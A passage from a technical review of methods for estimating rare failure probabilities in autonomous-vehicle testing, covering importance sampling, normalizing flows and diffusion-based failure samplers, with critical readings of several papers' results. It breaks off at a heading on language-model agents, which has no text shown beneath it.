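4. Give each collision the weight p(x)/q(x), a product of one ratio for the starting state and one for each manoeuvre.

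Ye and colleagues tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula, and capped its braking at 4.5 m/s² because the original never collides. Plain sampling from the Gaussian mixtures gave a collision probability of 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ and needed 720,000 runs to bring the 95% interval within ±20%. TrimFlow gave 1.48 × 10⁻⁴ and reached the same precision after 100,000 runs, 86% fewer. Unlike in the 2018 highway study, no uncounted search for a proposal offsets this saving.

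The two estimates differ by 11%. Each has a standard error of about 10%, so chance could easily explain the gap, but the test was also too imprecise to detect a bias of that size.

The formulas suggest that the saving comes almost entirely from the starting states. If both flows fit their targets perfectly, their ratio is

q(m|s) = p(m, s)D(s) / [p(s)D(s)] = p(m|s).

The risk factor depends only on the state, so it cancels. In any given state, the leading car brakes exactly as often as in nominal traffic, and the runs differ from nominal ones only in their starting states. Ye and colleagues attribute the modest saving to an overly simple network. The cancellation may also explain it, and a larger network would not remove the cancellation.

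Another problem is that imperfect flows can bias the estimate. The program trains the two flows separately, so their ratio may not add up to one over all accelerations. Accept–reject sampling draws from the correctly scaled ratio, but the weight, as described, uses the unscaled one, so the program no longer divides by the density it sampled from. If the two flows disagree by 5% in the same direction at each of ten steps, the weight is off by 63%.

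The only baseline was plain sampling. There were three state variables and most of the change was in the starting state, so a Gaussian fitted by the cross-entropy method might have done as well.

### An error that no proposal removes

Both estimates in that test used the same Gaussian mixtures for the nominal distribution p, so their agreement is not evidence of how often the car would collide on a German highway.

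Suppose another driver makes a hard cut-in, swerving closely in front of the test car, in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The recordings happen to contain hard cut-ins at half that rate. The test car collides in 1% of hard cut-ins and never otherwise, so the true failure probability per encounter is 10 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows typical results from the fitted model with three proposals.

| Proposal | Runs | Collisions | Weight of each collision | Estimate (10⁻⁶) |
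|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted nominal model | 10 million | 50 | 1 | 5.0 ± 0.7 |
| Hard cut-in in half of all runs | 1 million | 5,000 | 0.001 | 5.00 ± 0.07 |
| Ideal proposal | 1 | 1 | 0.000005 | 5 exactly |

The weight in the second row is 0.0005/0.5, but the numerator should be 0.001. Every weight is therefore half its correct value, and so is their sum. The true value lies 7 standard errors above the first estimate and 71 above the second.

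The size of the inherited error depends on how failures arise. The estimate would be 25% too low if hard cut-ins caused only half of all collisions, and 75% too low if a collision required two independent hard cut-ins in the same encounter.

Anyone who knows the correct rate can fix the estimate without new simulations by doubling the weights of the same runs, which gives 10 × 10⁻⁶. Finding out that the rate is wrong is harder. A set of about 2,900 recorded encounters would contain 2.9 hard cut-ins on average, but roughly one such set in five would contain one or none.

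### Two fits to the same recordings

The choice of model for p can matter much more than a factor of two. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, fitted a normalizing flow and a kernel density estimate to the same 2,916 cut-ins from highD. The kernel density estimate puts a small Gaussian bump on every recorded cut-in and averages the bumps. Four numbers described each cut-in: the speeds of the two cars, the sideways speed of the car changing lanes, and the gap.

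The flow predicted held-out cut-ins better than the kernel estimate once the team used more than about 30% of the data. At the edges of the data, where collisions are most likely, the kernel estimate was better with 40% of the data or less, and the two were about equal with more. Yet when the team simulated a driver model on cut-ins from each, the kernel estimate gave a collision probability about 40 times higher than the flow did.

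De Gelder and colleagues point out that they have no true value against which to check the two estimates. Kernel estimates tend to put too much probability in the tails, and flows may put too little there. Both collision estimates fell as the team added data. The kernel estimate fell because more data make the bumps narrower and the tails thinner.

Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the disagreement. With all the data, 50 repetitions of the kernel method gave almost identical answers, because the fit has no random element and the simulation noise was small. Held-out recordings cannot show which model is right either. If the probability of a set of dangerous cut-ins is 1 in 100,000 under one model and 40 in 100,000 under the other, the expected numbers in a sample of 2,916 cut-ins are 0.03 and 1.2.

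The team also chose a kernel estimate as the proposal q, fitted to the most dangerous simulated cut-ins. They preferred to waste some runs on tails that were too heavy than to use tails so thin that the samples never reached some collisions. They did not test a flow as the proposal.

Engineers can at least include the scatter of the recordings in their error bars. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, split the variance of an estimate into two parts:

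total variance = variance from fitting p to limited data + average variance from simulation.

Standard error bars include only the simulation error. If the fitted rate of hard cut-ins rests on four recorded examples, its relative error is about 50%, and a simulation error of 1.4% adds almost nothing to that.

To measure the first part, Huang and colleagues generate many alternative sets of fitted parameters, for instance by resampling the recordings and refitting the model each time. They reuse the original simulations and multiply each old weight by the ratio of the refitted density to the original one, just as doubling the weights corrected the cut-in estimate. The spread of the resulting estimates gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty in the fitted parameters.

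This interval assumes that the chosen family of distributions contains the true one. It accounts for chance variation in what the cameras recorded, but it would not account for the 40-fold gap between a flow and a kernel estimate.

### Learning from a handful of failures

Engineers sometimes have only one or a few real failures to study. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) try to infer the hidden conditions behind such failures. They start from a simulation model with unknown settings z, such as how an aircraft responds to its controls, and train a flow q(z) to give higher probability to settings that explain the failure data.

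A flexible flow overfits when it has few data points. In the extreme case, maximum likelihood puts a narrow spike on each point. Dawson and colleagues prove that if the points are far apart, replacing one of the N points moves only its spike, which holds 1/N of the probability, so with four failures, a quarter of the learned distribution depends on each one.

Engineers commonly use two remedies. They can train several flows on random resamples of the failures and average them, but as the number of resamples grows, the average tends towards the same spikes in density. They can also penalise the flow for departing from a distribution learned on normal data. The spikes remain if the penalty is too weak, and the generated failures look like normal operation if it is too strong.

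The team's method, calibrated normalizing flows or CalNF, combines parts of both remedies:

1. Draw five resamples of the failure data, with replacement.
2. Train a single flow on the normal data and all five resamples. The flow takes a label of five numbers as an extra input. The label is all zeros for normal data and has a 1 in the i-th place for resample i.
3. Penalise differences between the five failure distributions, since all the resamples come from the same source.
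4. During training, also adjust one further label, c*, so that the flow fits the full set of failures.

The same network thus models both the failure distribution and the distribution of the plentiful normal data. Dawson and colleagues prove that the distance between the two distributions is at most L‖c*‖, where L limits how fast the flow's output can change with the label. The bound is useful only if L is small, which the loss itself does not ensure.

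The table shows how well each method fit held-out failure data. The scores are bounds on the log-likelihood per dimension, with standard deviations over four random seeds. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Problem | Failure data for training | Best penalty method | Averaged flows | CalNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy problem | 20 points | −1.04 ± 0.06 | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.90 ± 0.10 |
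| Seismic imaging | 4 measurements | 44.7 ± 0.4 | 46.1 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.3 |
| Drone with a failed control surface | 1 flight (58 time points) | 3.26 ± 1.54 | 6.65 ± 0.98 | 7.55 ± 0.60 |
| Airline network | 4 days | −2.23 ± 0.09 | −2.23 ± 0.06 | −2.11 ± 0.13 |

The averaged flows were slightly ahead of CalNF on the toy problem, although Dawson and colleagues state that CalNF did best on every problem. CalNF led the averaged flows on the other three problems, but only by about one standard deviation. Its advantage over the penalty methods is much clearer, especially on the drone problem.

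The team also removed parts of CalNF one at a time. On the drone, the score fell from 6.95 to −3.65 without resampling and to −9.22 without the normal flights. Keeping the label c* fixed instead of calibrating it raised the score slightly, to 7.86, so calibration did not help in this case.

The "single failure" in the paper's subtitle is the drone flight, which supplied 58 data points. With only one data point, all five resamples would be identical, so resampling would have no benefit. In the toy problem, which had 1,000 normal points, CalNF worked well with 100 or more failure points. Its performance declined between 50 and 20 failure points and dropped sharply below 20.

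The largest case study is the breakdown of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022, when the airline cancelled more than 16,000 flights. Dawson and colleagues built a queueing model of its ten busiest airports and fitted it to the first four days of the crisis. In a smaller model of the four busiest, ground delays rose at the three with severe cold (Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas) but not at Las Vegas. In the ten-airport model, Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix had a growing shortage of aircraft from the second day. Nearly half of the aircraft bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix passed through Denver or Midway first, so the disruption could plausibly have spread along those routes. Outsiders cannot check this directly because the aircraft's locations are not public.

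Dawson and colleagues state that CalNF does not estimate the risk of failure. The flow describes the conditions given that a failure happened, so estimating the risk also requires the failure rate. A single failure is too little data to estimate that rate precisely. If engineers observe one failure in a year of operation, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about one in 40 years to 5.6 a year.

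A flow trained this way could still serve as a first proposal for a simulator if engineers know the nominal distribution of the settings. It could easily miss other kinds of failure, like Markov chains that all start from one failure. Dawson and colleagues did not test this use.

### Percentiles of recorded futures

Engineers can also use recorded traffic to measure how unusual a generated scenario is. In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a scenario generator that takes a percentile as input. They measure danger by the post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. Given the 90th percentile, the generator is meant to produce a scenario more dangerous than 90% of the ways the same second of traffic could naturally continue over the next seven seconds.

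The percentile is therefore relative to one traffic situation. The smallest interval was one second or less in 32% of highD scenes with three to five vehicles and in 61% of those with nine or more. An interval of one second is at about the 68th percentile of danger in the sparse scenes and the 39th in the dense ones.

Each recorded situation shows only one outcome, so Liu and colleagues trained a network on 9,913 situations to predict the whole distribution of the interval. A diffusion model then generates the vehicles' movements, and a correction during its last denoising steps steers them towards the requested interval. With this steering, 1,422 of 1,440 requests (about 99%) ended within 5 percentile points of the target, compared with 25% without it.

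That success rate measures agreement with the network's own predicted distribution, which could be wrong. The team had 53,248 candidate situations but kept only those in which every vehicle stayed in view for the full seven seconds. This rule removed 81% of the candidates, and probably a disproportionate share of fast traffic, since fast cars go out of view sooner.

As it stands, the method ranks scenarios and does not estimate a failure probability. It computes no density for its scenarios, so there are no importance weights. Liu and colleagues suggest another route as future work. If the predicted distributions are right, natural futures are spread evenly over the percentiles r, and

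P_F = ∫₀¹ P(failure | r) dr.

Engineers could then test a planner at a grid of percentiles and average the failure rates. This requires the generated futures at each percentile to resemble natural ones in every respect that affects the planner, not only in the interval.

The paper's test of a rule-based planner allows a rough trial of the idea. For requests at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, other vehicles hit the planner's car from behind in 0%, 0.7%, 1.0%, 1.4% and 14.6% of scenarios. The average is 3.5%, compared with 1.0% when the planner drove among the recorded vehicles, but the 1.0% rests on one collision in 96 scenes, so the comparison is inconclusive. The rates are also unrealistic because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not brake.

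Rare failures lie far outside the tested range. If a planner fails only in the most dangerous 1 in 100,000 futures, the requests would have to reach the 99.999th percentile. The main evaluation set of 11,649 recorded scenes would contain about 0.1 futures that extreme, too few to check the prediction at that percentile.

### Evidence from outside the recordings

Recordings give good estimates for anything that happens often in them. For an event that never appears in n independent encounters, they give only an upper limit on its rate, about 3/n at 95% confidence. With 2,916 cut-ins, the limit is about 0.1%.

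Recorded traffic can support estimates of rarer failures when several conditions have to coincide and each is common enough to measure. When a collision requires three conditions that each occur in 1% of encounters, its probability is 10⁻⁶ if the conditions are independent and 10⁻² if they always occur together. A few thousand recordings can show that the conditions don't always occur together, but they cannot distinguish 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁵, so the estimate depends on the fitted model's assumptions about how the conditions are related.

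Simulated crash rates depend strongly on the assumed shape of the tail. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), a Gaussian model of driver behaviour produced significantly too few crashes. A power-law model, which has heavier tails, gave rates of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ in two comparisons, neither significantly different from real-world figures. TrimFlow's Gaussian mixtures also have Gaussian tails beyond their outermost components, so its nominal distribution may make extreme manoeuvres too rare.

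Crash statistics can correct some of the error in a traffic model fitted to normal driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, warn that such a model may not reproduce real crash rates. They add human error by letting each simulated driver occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle for a while. They then scale the probability of each kind of error to match the simulated frequencies of different crash types to official statistics as closely as possible. Each round multiplies a probability by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and they repeat the rounds until the crash frequencies settle. They apply importance sampling only after this calibration.

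In the cut-in example, this could restore the missing factor of two. But crash totals for human drivers do not determine the details of their errors. Frequent one-second lapses and rare three-second lapses might cause the same number of crashes between human drivers, while an automated car that brakes quickly might avoid nearly all the crashes that the short lapses would cause. A model that assumes short lapses and one that assumes long lapses would then give that car different failure probabilities.

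Crash videos supply some of the missing detail. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a network trained to predict how traffic scenes unfold. Its training data combine routine city driving with a second set that includes 6,194 crash clips and provides 51% of the training samples. The network can learn from these clips how vehicles move in a collision, but not how often collisions happen, because crashes are far more common in the training data than on real roads.

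## Diffusion models that generate failure scenarios

A diffusion model trained on failures can generate more of them, but its samples must be weighted to estimate how often failures happen. Most researchers check how closely the generated failures resemble those found by plain simulation. A few weight the samples to estimate a probability, but they have tested this on climate models and mathematical examples, not on vehicles.

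### Training a diffusion model towards failure

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiFS, a method that trains diffusion models to produce disturbances, such as sensor errors, that make a system fail. Like the cross-entropy method, DiFS starts with thresholds that are easier to meet than failure and moves toward failure in steps. Its network takes a safety score as an extra input, so a user can request a disturbance that should lead to a given score.

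1. Draw 10,000 disturbances from the nominal distribution and simulate them. Set a temporary threshold at the median score (the 30th percentile for the F-16), and train the model on all the disturbances and their scores.
2. Request 10,000 new disturbances, with target scores spread evenly between the temporary threshold and the failure threshold, and simulate them.
3. Add these runs to the stored data, and retrain the model on every stored run that scores at or below the temporary threshold.
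4. Move the threshold to the median (or 30th percentile) of the new scores, and repeat from step 2 until it reaches the failure threshold.

DiFS needs only scores from the simulator, whereas NOFIS and neural bridge sampling also need gradients. Giving the diffusion model a requested score as input speeds up the search. On a two-input problem, DiFS took four rounds on average, while a version without the score input took eight.

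The retraining uses no importance weights. This would do no harm if the model always reproduced the nominal mix of disturbances for the requested score, but an imperfect model changes the mix. Suppose a pendulum is equally likely to fall left or right, and one round of training makes left falls twice as common. In the next round, the model trains on those runs as ordinary data and learns the imbalance. The cross-entropy method would correct it by dividing by the density from which the samples were drawn.

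Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five systems with 2 to 1,200 random inputs, using 50,000 or 100,000 simulator runs for each. They compared it with a two-component Gaussian mixture fitted by the cross-entropy method, and with adaptive stress testing, which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to cause likely failures. They collected 1,000 reference failures per system by plain simulation. For a simulated lunar lander with a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, this took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core.

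The table shows results for the lander, which has 400 inputs, and for the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, which has 1,200. The failure rate is the share of generated runs that fail. Coverage is again the share of reference failures with a generated run nearby. Density measures how consistently the generated runs fall close to reference failures, and is about 1 for a perfect match.

| System and method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
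|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DiFS | 66.7% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lander, cross-entropy | 0% | none | none |
| Lander, adaptive stress testing | 91.2% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16, DiFS | 68.7% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16, cross-entropy | 42.4% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| F-16, adaptive stress testing | 41.0% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

Plain simulation would be unlikely to find even one lander failure in 100,000 runs, while two thirds of the trained model's samples were failures. The stress-testing agent produced failures even more often, but they were so alike that they covered only 3% of the reference set. On the F-16, the cross-entropy method's failure rate had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points over five random seeds, so the method probably worked with some seeds and not with others.

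The cross-entropy baseline may have been weak. If its two Gaussians had full covariance matrices, each matrix had 80,200 free entries on the lander problem, far too many to fit from batches of this size. The low-rank mixture from the same Stanford group would have been a stronger baseline.

The two-input problem is the artificial one from the neural bridge sampling paper, and its exact failure probability is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. Delecki and colleagues list 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, probably because of a misprinted exponent. A tenfold error in this probability changes none of the published scores.

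### Generated collisions at an intersection

Every DiFS run starts from the same situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to traffic, where the starting positions and speeds vary. A self-driving car enters a four-way intersection from the south and meets one other vehicle. At each of 23 time steps, random errors affect the car's measurements of the other vehicle's position and velocity, which gives 92 random inputs. The model takes the starting positions and speeds as input and generates a sequence of errors that should cause a collision.

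The team trained one model for each direction the other vehicle could come from. They generated more than 1,000 failures per direction and compared them with 1,017 to 1,892 failures from plain simulation, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. The cross-entropy baseline used a Gaussian.

| Other vehicle comes from | Failure probability | Failure rate, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
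|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| West | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The diffusion model had better coverage than the Gaussian in every case and a higher failure rate in every case except north. It also avoided some of the Gaussian's distortions. The Gaussian produced too many failures of a rare kind in the east case and largely missed two common groups of failures in the west case.

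Wang and colleagues conclude that the generated failures were varied in all four cases, but in the west case more than half of the reference failures had no generated run nearby. For the south case, they explain that the model missed a few trajectories in which the vehicles steered abnormally after colliding. Those misses matter little because the run had already failed, but a few trajectories cannot account for a coverage of 0.80, which leaves about 200 of the 1,028 reference failures uncovered.

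Even a perfect generator would leave some reference failures uncovered by chance. Delecki and colleagues count a reference failure as covered if a generated run is closer to it than its fifth-nearest reference failure. With equal numbers of generated runs and reference failures from the same distribution, the probability that a failure's five nearest neighbours are all reference failures, which leaves it uncovered, is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If Wang and colleagues used the same rule, a perfect generator would have missed about 30 failures in the south case.

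### Why failure rate and coverage are not a failure probability

The south case has the lowest failure probability in the table but the highest generated failure rate. Reading the generated rates as risks would make the south case seem 44 times as dangerous as the north case, although its failure probability is about 520 times lower.

A generator's failure rate depends on how well its training worked. In the gust example, a bell curve centred on the crash threshold produces crashes in half of all runs, wherever the threshold is. The true failure probability is about 10⁻⁶ with a threshold of 4.75 and about 10⁻⁹ with a threshold of 6, but only the importance weights reflect this difference.

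The failure rate limits how efficient a weighted estimate can be. If a share s of the generated runs fail, the relative squared error after N runs is at least (1/s − 1)/N, with equality only if every failure has the same weight. At best, the north model could therefore be about six times as efficient as plain simulation, and the south model about 190,000 times. The south model could be a very good proposal, but Wang and colleagues published no weighted estimate that would test this.

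Coverage and density are poor measures of whether a generator produces different failures in the right proportions. Suppose region A contains 80% of all failures and region B 20%, and a generator produces failures in B at a tenth of the correct rate but matches the failures within each region. With 1,000 generated and 1,000 reference failures, coverage falls only from 0.97 to 0.86, which is still higher than in three of the four intersection cases. Density stays at about 1 because the extra samples in A exactly offset those missing from B.

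Both scores also require a large set of reference failures. The 707 million plain simulation runs that supplied the south failures were already enough to estimate the failure probability to within about 3%. When estimating that probability by plain simulation would take too much computation, collecting the reference set that way would too.

In a follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) explain why they had trained four separate models, one for each direction. When they used a single model for all directions, the north failures quickly dominated the training data, and the model missed the rest. For estimation, that imbalance is partly correct. If the other vehicle is equally likely to come from each direction, the north case accounts for 87% of the total failure probability, and the ideal proposal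 would sample it 87% of the time. But engineers looking for faults want to see all four cases. Separate models can serve both purposes, because engineers can estimate a probability for each direction and average the four.

### Faster generators and crash datasets

The same follow-up used generated failures inside the car's planner, which had to avoid them in real time. The original models take 1,000 denoising steps, so the team trained single-step copies, which cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. In the north case, the failure rate rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, which alone would suggest that the faster model was better, but coverage dropped from 0.90 to 0.20. Coverage also fell by 0.06 to 0.20 in the other cases. Wang and colleagues describe the sampling quality as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the north result.

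To measure the planner's safety, the team returned to counting collisions in plain simulation. They counted 11 in 130,000 runs with the new planner and 29 in the same number of runs with the standard one. The improvement is statistically convincing, but with either planner the car failed to reach its destination in time in about 86% of runs.

Other researchers use generators to create test scenarios. *RiskFlow* (2026) presents a generator that produces dangerous traffic for stress-testing in a single step, which is meant to avoid the long computation of diffusion models. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which uses real crash data to guide both how a simulated crash develops and how often each type of crash appears. Its developers built a dataset of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, which revealed differences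 in safety between five driving planners more clearly than the existing nuScenes dataset did.

Such a dataset is useful for comparing planners, but a planner's collision rate on it does not estimate its collision rate per kilometre driven, because the scenarios are dangerous by design. Matching the real mix of crash types corrects the proportions between types but not the overall crash frequency.

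Nissan supported the work on DiFS, and one of its employees is a co-author. Toyota researchers helped develop a method called DiffTilt. Both papers measure how well a method finds failures, but they either estimate the failure probability with plain simulation or don't estimate it.

### Weights for a whole denoising path

The density q(x) of a diffusion model's output is hard to compute, but the density of a single denoising path is easy. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so a path from pure noise x_K to a finished condition x₀ has the density

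q(x_K) · q(x_(K−1)|x_K) · … · q(x₀|x₁).

The weight also needs a nominal density for the whole path. The program can get one by imagining the path in reverse, starting from a condition x₀ drawn from the nominal distribution p and adding noise with known Gaussian steps F(x_k|x_(k−1)). The weight is then

w = p(x₀) · F(x₁|x₀) · … · F(x_K|x_(K−1)) / [q(x_K) · q(x_(K−1)|x_K) · … · q(x₀|x₁)].

Summing w over the generated paths that end in failure and dividing by the total number of generated paths gives an estimate of P_F. The estimate is correct on average because the density of noising paths from any given x₀ integrates to one. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of this weight. The weight would also suit the Stanford experiments, where the nominal distribution of sensor errors is a known Gaussian.

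Small mismatches between the two sets of steps add up along the path. Suppose each of 1,000 steps adds an independent random term with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the logarithm of the weight. The total then has a standard deviation of 1.6, and the estimate needs about 12 times as many samples as one with equal weights.

An alternative is the probability-flow equation from the first section, which gives the density of the finished sample. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* tests this on tropical cyclones near Miami. The researchers steered a climate model towards cyclones, computed each sample's density with and without the steering, and used the ratio as its weight. Steering made cyclones about ten times as common. At the strictest detection setting, there were 38 cyclones in about 4,700 steered samples, compared with six in the same number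 of unsteered samples.

The relative error fell only from 41% to 34%. With equal weights, 38 cyclones would have given an error of about 16%, so the spread in the weights cancelled most of the gain. Full-strength steering made the weights vary even more, so the researchers reduced it to a tenth. Each weighted sample took 33 times as much computation as a plain one, while plain sampling could have reached 34% with about 1.5 times as many samples. The researchers acknowledge that plain sampling took less computation, though they expect steering to compare better for rarer events and with faster density calculations.

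### DiffTilt and its claim of exactness

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, describe their search for failures as exact importance sampling. They first train a diffusion model p(x, y) on pairs of inputs x and the system's responses y. A second network, the surrogate S(x, y), learns from simulator runs to give higher scores to more dangerous pairs. The search then aims at the tilted distribution

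p_β(x, y) = p(x, y) · exp(βS(x, y)) / Z,

where β sets the strength of the tilt and Z is the average of exp(βS) under p. Since p/p_β = Z exp(−βS), the failure probability under p is Z times the average of exp(−βS) over tilted samples, with safe ones counted as zero.

This identity is exact for samples from p_β, but DiffTilt as tested does not draw such samples. It approximates the tilted distribution by moving each denoising step along the gradient of the surrogate, evaluated at a prediction of the finished sample. It then chooses one of several candidates with probability proportional to exp(βS), which applies the tilt a second time. It does not compute Z or any weights to correct for these differences, and it stops at the first failure, so it gives no probability estimate.

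Khandait and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that reach a given average surrogate score, the tilted distribution is the closest to p in KL divergence. But even with exact samples and weights, it would not be the best proposal for estimating P_F, because the zero-variance proposal, q_opt, depends on the true failures and not on the surrogate.

They also prove that tilting makes failures more common if failures tend to have higher surrogate scores than safe runs. The proof is sound, but engineers cannot check the condition before finding the failures. The surrogate starts from only 4 to 16 simulated runs, and its scores are in units of the standard deviation of the observed safety scores. The tests used β from 10 to 100. At β = 10, if the surrogate scores a failure region one unit too low, that region's probability relative to the other failure regions falls by a factor of about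 22,000, so a strong tilt can make the sampler miss it.

Two of the published conditions contain errors. The assumption that links scores to failures has its inequality reversed. A corollary about very strong tilts compares the lowest score among failures with the lowest score among safe runs, but it should use the highest score among safe runs. If all failures score 5 and safe runs score 0 or 10, the published condition holds, but a strong tilt would produce only safe runs. An earlier proposition states the condition correctly.

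Khandait and colleagues also claim an advantage over methods that choose inputs but leave the system's response to chance. If a dangerous input has probability δ and then causes a failure with probability ε, such methods can sample the input more often, but still produce a failure in only a fraction ε of the runs with that input. Tilting the input and response together makes both rare events more likely. In all their benchmarks, however, the input fully determines the response, and they show that tilting both is then the same as tilting the input alone. For a system with random responses, other methods in this field get the same benefit by including the disturbances in x.

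The tests compared DiffTilt with FReaK, a method that fits a linear model to the system's dynamics, by counting how many of ten attempts found at least one failure. On an automatic transmission, FReaK always succeeded, while DiffTilt found no failures for three of the ten requirements. Two of these concerned gear changes, where many different inputs have the same safety score, so the surrogate's gradient gives no direction. DiffTilt did better on one requirement for a line of five cars, needing 10 to 18 runs where FReaK needed about 110. It also succeeded in all 60 attempts at six tractor-trailer tasks, compared with 33 for FReaK's search. In those tasks, the "failure" was a successful parking or driving manoeuvre, and DiffTilt had a more detailed measure of progress to guide it.

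These counts exclude the 4,000 trajectories used to train the diffusion model. For the line of cars, FReaK needed about 350 runs on average to find a failure of all six requirements. A trained model can be reused for new requirements, but six were far too few to offset the training runs.

### Sequential Monte Carlo along the denoising path

Subedi and colleagues compute the correction that DiffTilt leaves out. Their method, DireSMC, starts from a diffusion model of the nominal distribution and steers a population of samples, called particles, towards a rare event. The event occurs when a quantity φ(x), such as the average temperature of a region, reaches a threshold.

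1. At each denoising step, predict the finished sample for every particle. Compute a reward r, which is close to zero if the prediction is well past the threshold and strongly negative if it falls short.
2. Shift the mean of the denoising step along the gradient of the reward, and draw the next point.
3. Update the particle's weight to account for the shift and the change in reward.
4. When the weights become too uneven, copy particles with large weights and drop those with small ones. Then spread the copies out with Markov chain moves.
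5. At the end, remove the final reward from each weight, add up the weights of the particles in which the event occurs, and divide by the number of all particles.

The steered and unsteered steps are Gaussians with the same variance and different means, so their density ratio has a simple formula. In step 3, the logarithm of the weight changes by

r_(k−1)(x_(k−1)) − r_k(x_k) − (ζ²/2)‖∇r_k(x_k)‖² − ζ ∇r_k(x_k)·ε,

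where ε is the random noise drawn in the step and ζ depends on the step size. The last two terms correct for the steering. If it moves the mean by 0.2 standard deviations and the noise adds another 0.5 in the same direction, they multiply the weight by exp(−0.02 − 0.1), or 0.89. Without step 4, the rewards would cancel by the end and only these corrections would remain. The program already has the gradient and the noise, so updating the weight needs no further network evaluations.

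Subedi and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any number of particles and any choice of reward, though a poor reward increases the variance. The proof applies to the distribution the diffusion model samples in a finite number of steps. The error from using a finite number of steps shrinks as that number grows, but in the tests it was larger for rarer events.

The first test used a two-dimensional mixture of seven Gaussians with known answers. With 1,000 particles, the coefficient of variation stayed about the same as the event's probability fell from 6.9 × 10⁻³ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The second test used a climate emulator, a diffusion model trained on the output of a physical climate model, to estimate how often the Pacific Northwest has an extremely hot and dry July. The table gives results from 16 repetitions with 1,024 particles and 200 denoising steps.

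| Reference probability | Estimate divided by reference | Coefficient of variation | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 7% | 9 |
| 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 11% | 47 |
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 8% | 1,413 |

The speed-ups account for the extra computation per particle, which is seven to eight times that of a plain sample according to the figures. They do not include the trial runs that the team used to choose the method's settings. With 16 repetitions, each coefficient of variation is uncertain by nearly a fifth and each speed-up by about a third. The reference for the rarest event is based on roughly 140 occurrences in ten million plain samples, so it is uncertain by about 8%. These limitations do not undermine the main result, because plain sampling needs far more computation as the event gets rarer.

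The rarest event was also about 1,400 times as likely as it would be if heat and dryness were independent, and DireSMC estimated this ratio to within about 6%. Collisions that require several conditions at once pose the same problem. But the emulator is the nominal distribution here, so any error in how it combines heat and dryness carries over into the estimate.

Diffusion models are also used to sample rare molecular states, for example in *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* (2026). *METALICA* (2026), another paper on molecules, warns that sequential Monte Carlo needs large batches and small denoising steps to be accurate, and that these requirements become more demanding for rarer events. DireSMC's errors were nearly constant on two kinds of problem, which is encouraging, but it may still have this difficulty on harder ones.

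### Applying the method to a vehicle

In the climate tests, the program can read the temperature directly from the generated sample, but it has to run a driving simulator to learn whether a sequence of sensor errors causes a collision. With the climate settings, DireSMC would need about 205,000 simulator runs, because it uses the score and its gradient for every particle at every step. Plain simulation would need about 16 million runs to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ with an error of 8%. DireSMC loses this advantage if the simulator provides no gradients, because estimating them by changing each of the intersection's 92 inputs in turn would raise its total to 19 million runs.

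A surrogate like DiffTilt's could supply the rewards and gradients instead. The estimate stays correct on average whatever the reward, so the program would have to simulate only the 1,024 finished samples and the runs used to train the surrogate. For Gaussian sensor errors, it would not need a trained diffusion model of the nominal distribution, because the score that guides the denoising has an exact formula. None of the studies described here tested this combination on a vehicle.

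Its main risk is a failure region that the surrogate wrongly predicts is safe. Steering would move particles away from that region, and resampling would drop most of those that remained. Nearly every estimate would then be too low, as in the earlier two-region example.

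## Language-model agents tested with altered copies of themselves

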